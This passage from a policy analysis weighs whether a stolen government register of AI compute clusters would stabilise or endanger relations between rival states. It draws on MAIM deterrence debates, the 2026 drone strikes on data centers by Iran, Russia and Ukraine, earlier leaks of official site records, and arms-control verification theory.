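A stolen register could also help with a circular problem that MIRI found in the proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But a state can't convincingly threaten activity it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see that activity. The register would give the thief some visibility without anyone's agreement.

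Stealing a register can deter the victim only if the victim knows about the theft. If Beijing secretly copied an American register, American leaders would have no new reason for restraint. If it then revealed that it had the list, they could close the breach, move work between sites and change their protective measures. The disclosure might deter them for a while, but these changes would make the list outdated.

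A secret theft of the register could still reassure the country that stole it. If the records showed no hidden clusters and no unusual runs, Beijing might drop a plan it had made for the worst case, much as the U-2 photographs gave Eisenhower grounds to resist demands for more bombers. But China's leaders would also need to know what the chips are for, since a list of enormous clusters with no stated use would do little to reassure them.

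Stability in MAIM also depends on each side being able to see the other's clusters. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. A stolen register informs only the country that stole it. Outsiders can already see far more of America's clusters than of China's, so the argument that leaks stabilise applies better to American theft of a Chinese register, which would narrow that gap, than to Chinese theft of an American one, which would widen it.

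Inspections could provide the useful part of this information with less risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems might one day examine a data center's code and commands on site and report only whether it was creating a dangerous new model, which is what a rival most needs to know. The register might instead reveal locations, capacities and protective measures without reliably showing whether the project was dangerous.

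Some of MAIM's supporters might nevertheless accept weaker security in exchange for visibility. Delaney lists policies that would follow from preferring MAIM to an American race, and one is not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other countries can see into American projects and cyberattacks remain effective. Delaney doesn't endorse this, and offers a separate list for people who prefer the race. The same reasoning would suggest guarding a register less carefully.

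Leaving the register open to theft would be a mistake even for a government that believed in MAIM, because it could not choose who stole the file. A leak that reassured Beijing could be much more dangerous if someone else obtained it. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might not respond to deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

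### The argument that a leak would tempt a first strike

The opposing view is that a complete list makes a disabling attack look possible. Planners who no longer have to account for undiscovered clusters might attack before the list goes out of date.

A register would make sabotage or attack more likely only if a lack of information was holding the rival back. That is doubtful for the largest American sites, which are already public. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique of MAIM that he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Learning where the last few targets are would not remove that obstacle.

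A complete register could even discourage an attack. Suppose planners believe that 15 sites hold nearly all of a competitor's useful capacity. A strike would look more promising if the stolen register confirmed this, but hopeless if it listed 60 more sites that could take over the work. The appeal of a strike therefore depends on how concentrated the chips are, as well as on how complete the register is.

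An attack on AI clusters also differs from a successful nuclear first strike because it would not destroy the victim's means of retaliation. The victim would still have its missiles, submarines and hackers. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, similarly argued that sabotaging a rival's AI project would not generally prevent the rival from sabotaging yours. The attacker would still have to expect a response, whatever information it had stolen.

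Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of this response could prevent an attack altogether. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data center would be an even greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a conventional or nuclear warhead, which might make Beijing especially reluctant to launch one.

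Fear of falling permanently behind could still outweigh these dangers. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack any project that comes close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other's AI work so intensely that it could easily misread what it sees.

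The register's schedule of planned runs could add to this pressure more than its list of sites, because it sets a deadline. If the rival's leaders learn that a company will start the largest run in history in August, they may conclude that they have until then to decide whether to act. If they also believe that the run could give the other side a lasting advantage, they may act on poor evidence because waiting seems worse. Yet the planned date could easily change, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed.

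Leaders' beliefs can matter more than the facts, Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. Even if no AI system could disarm a nuclear power, fear of one could lead to an attack. By the same reasoning, an incomplete register could tempt leaders to sabotage or attack listed sites if they wrongly believed it was complete.

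Stealing a list of sites is espionage, the lowest step on the escalation ladder, but the same list would also help in preparing an attack. If American officials discovered the theft during a crisis, they would have to consider that an attack might be planned. They might then respond more strongly than Beijing expected, especially if the thief had also taken the answers about protective measures.

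Mueller doubts that China would necessarily want to disrupt American projects. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work, then copy the results and put them to use faster. In that case it would have little use for a target list, because sabotage would interrupt the research it hoped to steal. Its spies would be much more interested in algorithms and models than in the capacities of data centers.

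The sites could also become targets in a war that started over something else. Mueller gives the example of a conflict over Taiwan, in which either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. In such a war, the attacker would not have to show that a particular training run was dangerous, so a list of large data centers would be useful even without information about what they were training.

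### How likely the different steps are

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming the ones before it hold. There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. There is a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying them gives

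0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about one in four. The result is a rough judgment, and small changes matter. If each probability were ten percentage points higher, the answer would be 39 percent.

One commenter on the review guessed that there was about a 95 percent chance that China would use the milder kinds of sabotage, but only about a 20 percent chance that it would use direct strikes or anything more extreme. Other participants in the debate also consider cyberattacks much more likely than missiles, partly because states already use cyberattacks against each other.

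A list of sites would help an adversary most with the least likely steps. A physical strike requires a location, but a location may be nearly useless to someone trying to interfere with a project unnoticed. The answers about protective measures would be more useful for that kind of interference, which is what most of these writers expect. A damage assessment that considers only missile strikes would therefore focus too heavily on locations.

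States are also more likely to take the milder steps because they have little to lose by trying them. Mueller notes that defenses discourage an attack only if the attacker has something to lose by attempting it. If a state has almost nothing to lose, it may try even when it will probably fail. Information that saves a saboteur a little work could therefore lead to more attempts, though most of them might achieve nothing.

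### Hiding and dispersing clusters after a theft

A government that discovered a breach would probably want to make the stolen list less useful. It could encourage companies to spread their work over more sites, reveal less about those sites and protect them better. Whether this would make the world safer depends on which theory of stability is right.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats moving data centers underground mostly as a bad sign. In its account, the standoff works because each side can see and disrupt the other's projects, and even rumors of fortified data centers could alarm a rival. The paper also argues that building underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center. If an ordinary American site takes about two years from approval to running chips, a buried one might take six to ten, and a rival could interfere at any time before it was finished.

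Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States to conceal and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them, and keep enough spare capacity to survive an attack. The two governments would also promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In his view, nuclear peace came from each side's confidence that it could survive a first strike and retaliate, and MAIM replaces that confidence with a constant threat to strike first. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give either side a reason to attack.

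*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience. It proposes making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption, without trying to win the race or slow it down. On this view, if the theft of a register persuaded the United States to spread out its clusters, the country might eventually be safer, even though the theft had helped a rival.

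Dispersal has drawbacks that these proposals don't remove. Mueller points out that most defenses require a country to duplicate investment and work less efficiently before any attack happens. Protecting only some parts of the industry may gain the country little, because an attacker can choose the exposed ones. A company might also find it harder to carry out a single training run across many small sites than at one large site.

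*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if large AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that could no longer slow a project quietly would have to accept it or consider open force. This objection to better protection is strongest if the rival still believes that the project threatens its survival. If Mazarr is right that the danger will grow gradually, the rival may accept the project.

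If companies responded to a breach of the register by hiding their clusters, a second breach could also do far more damage than the first. Companies might move their work into smaller buildings that outsiders could not identify, but if they still had to report every building, the register might become the only complete list of sites.

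## What the attacks on data centers in 2026 show about targeting

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers with drones in 2026. These attacks are a rough test of the worry that an enemy would learn where to strike from a stolen register, because an assessor can look up what outsiders already knew about some of the sites.

### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was responding to Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli attack that had begun in February. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence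 operations.

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that banks and payment platforms lost digital services. They report that another attack, about a month later, damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. They don't say whether Iran aimed at that building or gave a reason for the attack, or how the attack affected Oracle's customers. Iran also declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle. The declaration listed only owners, so an attacker would still have had to find their buildings.

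In September AWS told customers that it could not restore data hosted exclusively at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. AWS added that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data that they could still copy. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) quotes a broader statement that the loss covered everything hosted exclusively "in this region". In both versions, customers lost only data that they had not stored outside the affected sites or region.

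Neither Brookings nor the Modern War Institute investigated or explained how Iran found the buildings. Neither mentions a stolen register, but since they didn't investigate, this is only weak evidence that Iran found them without one.

### Strikes by Russia and Ukraine

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). On September 25 Russia hit a Kyiv office building that housed a Datagroup data center. The next day it hit a Cosmonova data center in another office building, shutting the data center down and interrupting several television channels. The Russian Defense Ministry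 justified the attacks by saying that the data centers handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry also said data centers run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar gave the Ukrainian military high-speed internet.

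Ukraine responded in October with strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes this as the first time data centers had become part of Ukraine's air campaign. Overnight on October 7–8, drones started a fire at a site in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut the site down completely. On October 9 they hit a second site, in the Kaluga region. Yandex said in a statement that several modules there were out of action (quoted in Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). On October 11 another attack shut down a third site, in Vladimir.

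The outages stopped customers from booking taxis and using banking services across dozens of cities in Russia, as well as in Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company has not said how many of them the attacks affected.

President Zelensky gave retaliation as the reason. "We hit back. I can't give you all the details," he said, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

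The campaign then spread to other companies. By October 23 Ukraine had also hit a data center belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Experts expected repairs to take months or years. The Sber site was hit while it was still under construction and had no customers.

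### What outsiders knew about the sites

The Yandex sites are the best-documented cases. Yandex uses three supercomputers to train AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Yandex's blog for these locations. Yandex's web page *Supercomputers* gives the number and model of the chips in Chervonenkis. In September 2026, weeks before the strike, employees at Sasovo showed off the equipment and named the town where they worked, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026).

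A planner could therefore have identified these two sites, and some of the AI hardware inside them, without secret records. Ukraine's planners may still have used agents, intercepted messages or even a stolen Russian file, and Zelensky's remark doesn't rule out any of these. But estimating the added value of a register doesn't require knowing which source Ukraine used. Anyone who stole a list of the locations and chip types of Yandex's supercomputers would have learned almost nothing new, because Yandex had already published both.

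It is also uncertain whether Ukraine was aiming at the data center in Sasovo, which stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant under sanctions from several Western countries. On the day of the strike, Meduza reported that it was unclear which of the two was the target. Strikes on two more Yandex data centers over the next three days make it much less likely that the one in Sasovo was hit by accident, and Zelensky spoke of data centers when he commented on that strike. But Ukraine has not described its planning, so its intent to hit the data center is still inferred from the pattern of attacks.

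It is harder to explain how Russia found the Kyiv data centers. They were in office buildings, where an analyst looking for large cooling equipment in satellite images would probably have missed them. Hosting companies often have to tell customers where their servers are, so Russia might have learned the addresses that way, but this is a guess. The strikes do show that an enemy can easily find some sites that are hard to spot in satellite images.

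### A target too small for the 2024 proposal

Chervonenkis is the most powerful of Yandex's three supercomputers. It has 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak of about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Its total peak is

1,592 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 4.97 × 10^17 operations per second

or about the same as 500 H100s. The cluster threshold in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was about 200 times higher, so a Russian register with the same threshold would not have included Chervonenkis. Colossus 2 has roughly 3,000 times its capacity.

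Yandex mattered to Ukraine because of its importance inside Russia. A high threshold keeps small clusters out of a register, but it doesn't protect them from an enemy that chooses targets by how much their loss would harm the country they are in.

AI training also seems to have been a small part of what these sites did. Yandex says its Chervonenkis supercomputer uses 583 kilowatts. If the other two supercomputers used as much, the three together would need about 1.7 megawatts. The three data centers had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex may have added AI chips since it published that figure, but the widespread outages also suggest that most of the equipment served ordinary customers. Kaluga housed none of the three supercomputers, so stopping AI training was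 probably not Ukraine's only aim.

Yandex has not disclosed whether the attacks damaged the supercomputers. If they did, sanctions would make the American-designed chips hard to replace. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the attacks to set Russian AI back further but barely affect the global race, because Russia was already years behind.

### How the attacker's aim changes what it must know

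Iran, in the Modern War Institute's reading, wanted to punish American companies and the regional organizations that depended on them, and to threaten more of the same. Almost any large American-owned data center in range would serve that purpose. An attacker with a narrower aim needs to know more:

| Aim | What the attacker must know | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm a company or an economy | Where an important data center is | Yandex, and probably AWS |
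| Cut off a military user | Which sites serve that user | Claimed by Iran in Bahrain and by Russia in Kyiv |
| Stop one AI project | Which sites the developer uses, where it keeps copies of the model, and when the run takes place | None known |

The claims about military users are poor evidence that the attackers knew what each site was doing. A government that has bombed a commercial building has a reason to call it a military target, whatever it knew beforehand. Brookings and Meduza report the claims without supporting evidence. Even after the strikes, outsiders disagreed about what Yandex's servers had been doing. Zelensky suggested that the attacks had reduced activity by automated social media accounts, but others soon disputed this.

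Not knowing what a site does would be a much greater handicap to a state trying to stop a particular developer. TechSpot counts around 115 data centers in the six countries of the Gulf Cooperation Council. An attacker that hit four of them at random would have about a 3.5 percent chance (4/115) of hitting the one the developer used. A real attacker would do better than chance by reading the news, especially if the developer was using a well-known site. But if the developer was renting space in an ordinary-looking building, a register that named tenants could be very useful to the attacker.

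News reports also cover only the sites that attackers found. If Iran or Ukraine looked for other data centers and didn't find them, the public would probably never know. The attacks show that some sites were easy enough to find, but not what share of a country's sites an enemy could find without a register.

### How much work moved elsewhere

Some owners coped much better with the loss of one site than with the loss of several. Datagroup said that all its services kept running from backup sites after the strike in Kyiv. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex moved work out of Sasovo after the first attack but warned customers that they might be unable to create new cloud resources. After the third attack, its cloud platform was in "emergency mode", and the company advised customers to consider recovery plans that did not rely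 only on its remaining infrastructure.

The pattern was similar at AWS. Amazon said that the damage had spread across several Availability Zones, its term for the major nodes of its network, and that its services could not withstand damage that widespread.

A register that linked all of a company's sites would show an attacker which ones the company could fall back on. This would have given Ukraine a modest advantage against Yandex, because the company had only five or six data centers in Russia, and Ukraine hit three of them anyway. The advantage would be greater against a developer that rented space from several landlords under secret contracts.

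None of the companies has published enough to show what fraction of its work moved, or how quickly. Their experience also may not apply to AI training, because a bank needs its payment system back within minutes, while a developer can leave a training run idle for a week and continue from a saved copy.

### A frontier project in a major power's interior

The strikes on Yandex weaken the assumption that data centers are safe inside a large country with nuclear weapons. Ukraine hit data centers in five regions of Russia. Vogt and Kollars expect countries such as the United States and China to have some protection because most of their data centers will be inside their own borders, but they make an exception for "the most aggressive strategic attacks".

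Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for more than four and a half years, so it did not have to decide whether hitting a data center was worth starting a war. A Chinese attack on a cluster in Texas, or an American attack on one in Inner Mongolia, would probably begin a war between nuclear powers. The Gulf strikes are an even weaker guide to such a case, because Iran hit American-owned buildings in third countries near its own territory.

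The attacks also can't show how much the most sensitive parts of a register, such as a schedule of planned training runs or a description of protective measures, would have helped the attackers. The timing of the attacks has simpler explanations than a training schedule. Iran struck in response to an attack on its own territory, and Ukraine struck about two weeks after Russia began damaging Ukrainian data centers. Nobody has reported that either country was trying to interrupt a particular run.

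### Iran's later threats and the addresses posted online

In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made a similar threat to CNN at the end of November. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that this threat applied only if the US launched new strikes, and only to the Middle East. Rezaei predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century". TechSpot considers a collapse of the American economy unrealistic but thinks a sustained attack could hurt economies in the region.

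Rezaei also claimed that Iran had drawn up a list of American economic targets in the region. If so, the list presumably includes data centers, but nobody outside the Iranian government can say how complete it is or where the information came from. American records of exported chips, like those under the proposed Chip Security Act, could help Iran distinguish data centers full of AI chips from ordinary cloud sites. The records would be of little help in identifying Stargate UAE, the AI campus in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and Nvidia, because Iran has already threatened it by name.

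When the celebrity news outlet TMZ posted a clip of the interview on X, many Americans replied, mostly as a joke, that Iran should attack the data centers near their homes instead. They were angry about the centers' pollution, noise and water use. Some posted a map of every data center in the United States, and others posted addresses.

The posts could not have helped Iran with the sites it was threatening, because those are on another continent. But they do show that there is little secrecy about the location of a data center its neighbors dislike. A map of every data center doesn't show which few matter most, but Epoch AI's public database already supplies much of that information for the largest AI sites. If addresses appear online soon after a register leaks, an assessor should check whether they came from the stolen file or from a neighbor who dislikes the data center.

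### How owners and governments responded

AWS promised to replace its damaged equipment, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that AWS or any other cloud company in the Gulf can reasonably assure customers that the disruption will not recur. Insuring such sites now costs more. Even so, investors have not abandoned the region, and the Modern War Institute notes that Saudi Arabia and Oman are still planning data centers of several gigawatts.

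Yandex arranged for three competitors to help its customers move. One was VK Cloud, which belongs to the same company as VKontakte. Ukraine hit VKontakte's server farm later in October. No known evidence connects that attack to the arrangement, but moving to a competitor protects customers only while the competitor's data centers are not attacked. Yandex also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes.

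These moves changed which records would be worth stealing. A list of the cloud customers at Sasovo on October 7 would have been badly out of date within days, although a record of the building's location would still have been accurate. Tenant records can go out of date much faster than location records, especially during a war.

Governments focused on protecting data centers. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said his ministry was working with the Defense Ministry on security at Yandex's sites. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, spoke of protecting facilities directly and of finding "unconventional solutions". Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defenses among the options, but warns that they are expensive and may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones. A stolen register would still give the correct location of a hardened site,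 and its entry on the site's protective measures would be more valuable to the thief.

The United Arab Emirates may be making a larger change. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a September Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the plan for Stargate UAE, originally a campus of ten square miles, is under review after the Iranian attacks. The country may not split up or move the campus. If it does, a register stolen before the review would describe a site that won't be built as planned, and a rival would learn more from the revised plan.

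## Earlier cases of stolen or misused official site records

Nobody has shown that Iran, Russia or Ukraine used stolen official records to pick data centers in 2026. Four older cases are a more direct test of what such records are worth, because each involved the exposure or alleged misuse of official files on sensitive sites:

| | US dams, 2013 | US chemical plants, 2024 | US civil nuclear sites, 2009 | UN inspections in Iraq, 1996–98 |
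|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Dams, rated by the harm if they failed | Chemical stocks, vulnerability assessments, security plans | Sites, activities, some building diagrams | Files on buildings and offices, intercepted radio traffic |
| Already public | Part | Probably little | Most | Very little |
| Who had access | An unauthorized user, possibly Chinese | An intruder, never publicly named | Anyone online | The United States, which was helping the inspectors |
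| Documented use | None | None, and no evidence of theft | None | Disputed: choice of bombing targets |
| Officials' view of the damage | Not stated | No sign that data left the system | No apparent damage | Denied misuse |

### A nuclear list that was mostly public

The accidental publication of a US nuclear declaration is the closest match to a leaked register of AI clusters, because the declaration was an official inventory of civilian sites. The United States declares these sites every year to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In May 2009 the Government Printing Office posted a 266-page draft of the first declaration on its website, after several offices had misunderstood its security markings.

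Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, investigated the release. According to its report *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), officials from three agencies saw no sign that the release had damaged national security. Most of the nuclear information was already on agency websites or in published documents, and the law barred classified information from the declaration. After the leak, the Department of Energy asked its laboratories to review their security, but it did not increase security at any of them. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who had found the document online, described the security implications as "zero" in the Associated Press's *US accidentally releases secret list of nuclear sites* (2009).

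The officials still thought that the document should never have been published, because it listed hundreds of facilities together. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* calls it surprising that the auditors accepted this view, since publication had done no harm. Both sides have a point, because a compiled list saves a hostile reader work, but how much depends on how hard it is to compile. Epoch AI has already done that work for about 100 of the largest AI data centers, so a leaked register would save a rival little effort on those and more on the rest.

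The finding of no damage is also weaker than it looks, because no agency formally assessed the effects of publication. The rules required an assessment only if the released information could harm national security, and the agencies had decided before the leak that it could not. At least in the Energy Department, those earlier reviews had considered the effects of giving the information to the IAEA, which is a different question from what a hostile reader could do with it.

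Some details in the declaration were new to outsiders. The public could already look up how much nuclear material a plant's license allowed it to produce, but the declaration gave actual annual production. A register of AI clusters could similarly show a site's operating capacity, where a permit gives only the maximum.

Officials also worried that other governments could check the list for omissions and press the IAEA to inspect American sites more thoroughly, which would take inspectors away from countries such as Iran. If the United States ever joined an agreement limiting AI clusters, a rival could search a stolen register for omissions in the same way.

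### Records of hazards and defenses

The US Army Corps of Engineers' National Inventory of Dams listed 87,359 dams in 2013, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2020). About 17 percent (14,726) had a "high hazard" rating. The rating describes how much harm a failure would cause, not the dam's condition or how easy it would be to attack.

In 2013 the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, reported that a hacker had entered the US Army Corps of Engineers' National Inventory of Dams that January, and that US intelligence agencies had traced the intrusion to China's government or military. The claim about China came from unnamed officials. A Corps spokesman confirmed only that an unauthorized person had been given access, including to fields the public could not see, and that the Corps had since revoked it. He did not mention China or say what the person had copied.

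Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of US counterintelligence, warned that the database could serve as a "roadmap" for an attack. Its hazard ratings would have let an attacker cut the list to about a sixth, but almost 15,000 dams would have remained. A ranking of AI clusters by capacity would narrow the choice much further, because a few sites hold much of the computing power.

The chemical plant records were more sensitive. Until July 2023, companies holding certain dangerous chemicals had to report them through an online tool run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies covered by the program also submitted vulnerability assessments and plans describing their existing and proposed security measures. These submissions are the closest precedent for the answers about protective measures that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required from AI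 companies.

In January 2024 an intruder got into a network device connected to the tool and used it several times over two days. CISA (2024) told the companies that its investigators had found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the device or taken any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder could not reach the keys. This finding is stronger evidence than the silence about the dams, because CISA looked for signs of theft and the encryption gave it a technical reason to expect none.

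If the intruder had taken the files, their usefulness would have depended partly on their age. Companies had submitted them over 16 years, so an old security plan might have described guards and equipment that the plant had since replaced, though its description of the site's layout could still have been accurate.

The tool also held the names, birth dates and, in some cases, passport numbers of people whom companies had submitted for checks against the government's terrorist watchlist. A foreign intelligence service might value these records more than the plans, because they would identify people with access to restricted areas. A register of AI clusters would create the same risk if it named the employees responsible for each site.

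### The inspections in Iraq and the bombing of December 1998

In Iraq, site records may have helped a state choose bombing targets. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. More than 7,000 inspectors served on it over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999).

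In 1996, UNSCOM began intercepting the radio traffic of the Iraqi security forces that were hiding evidence from its inspectors. The United States took over the operation in 1998. The same forces guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were also useful to anyone trying to overthrow him. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that the United States had given UNSCOM the material relevant to inspections and kept the rest. US officials told them that the material it kept had been of "scant value" against the Iraqi government.

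The Washington Post later reported that American technicians had also hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment to listen to Iraqi commanders, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that the Post's sources said UNSCOM had not known about this. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later recalled that the United States had wanted to know where Saddam was hiding, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

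In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. William Arkin, an independent defense analyst, wrote in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) that the folders UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection body, kept for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. He had studied the target list and consulted almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Of the 100 targets, only 13 were connected with chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, while 49 belonged to the regime and the organizations protecting it. The list included about 20 installations connected with Saddam's protection, whereas the 1991 bombing had hit just two.

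Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, was more cautious. He reported that bombs had hit several organizations UNSCOM was investigating, but said it was unclear whether the intelligence had guided the choice of targets. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* left out that uncertainty when it summarized his story and a similar one in the Washington Post, stating that both had reported that the information helped.

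A White House spokesman told CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had served "regime-change activities". The State Department denied working with UNSCOM to collect information for the purpose of undermining the regime, according to a news report archived by the Global Policy Forum. These denials did not cover using the information to plan air strikes, which the U.S. government justified as a way to weaken Iraq's weapons programs.

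The inspections probably helped the planners, though nobody outside the US government has shown how much. The overlap between UNSCOM's subjects and the bombed sites suggests they helped, but the United States also had satellites and other intercepts, and might have chosen many of the same headquarters without UNSCOM.

If Arkin is right, the most useful information was which office did what inside which building. Inspectors had learned this through years of access. A list of sites would not have contained it, and an AI register normally would not either. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies might well collect similar information, so their files could be more useful for targeting than the register.

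### Why monitoring can make a state less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring has to be good enough to catch cheating without giving the monitoring state too large a military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The paper uses Iraq as an example. In its account, Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the results to overthrow Saddam. The world therefore never got convincing evidence that the weapons programs had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003.

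Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. If the discounting of future payoffs is left out, the arming state keeps to an agreement when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what it expects to lose by cheating. S is its reward for complying, which it forfeits if the cheating is discovered. The model assumes that nobody can hide finished weapons, so the cheating is discovered if the secret program succeeds (probability λ). It is also discovered if the program has not succeeded but monitors detect it (probability τ). The right side is what it expects to gain: the chance of success times the benefit of being armed (G), minus the cost of the attempt (k).

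With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the expected gain from cheating is 5. If satellites and spies detect 30 percent of attempts, the expected loss is 3.7, so the arming state cheats. Inspections that detect 60 percent raise the loss to 6.4, and the agreement holds. But suppose the inspections also make the arming state easier to attack, so the monitoring state can demand better terms and the reward for compliance falls from 10 to 7. The expected loss then drops to about 4.5 and the agreement fails, even though inspections detect twice as many attempts as satellites and spies did.

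Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War arms agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. The most successful interwar agreement limited large warships, which states could count through espionage. Very large AI clusters may be similar, since satellites can find and roughly measure them. An agreement that limited only the size of these clusters might not need a detailed register.

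Limits on use would be harder to monitor. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to superintelligence, notes that verification needs more transparency when dangerous and harmless uses of a technology look alike. Such uses do look alike on AI chips, so an inspector would need to see a good deal of what happens inside a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities so that inspections don't expose unrelated secrets.

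### When rivals exchanged lists on purpose

The United States and Russia nevertheless gave each other detailed lists of their nuclear forces. Under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, each side reported the numbers, types and bases of its missiles, launchers and bombers every six months. Each could also inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The treaty barred either side from publishing exact coordinates or site diagrams unless both agreed, so those details went only to the main rival.

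Baker and colleagues cite a similar precedent to argue that declaring AI data centers may be tolerable. They acknowledge that an adversary could in theory use the declarations to pick targets, but the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from sharing the locations of their nuclear bases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA.

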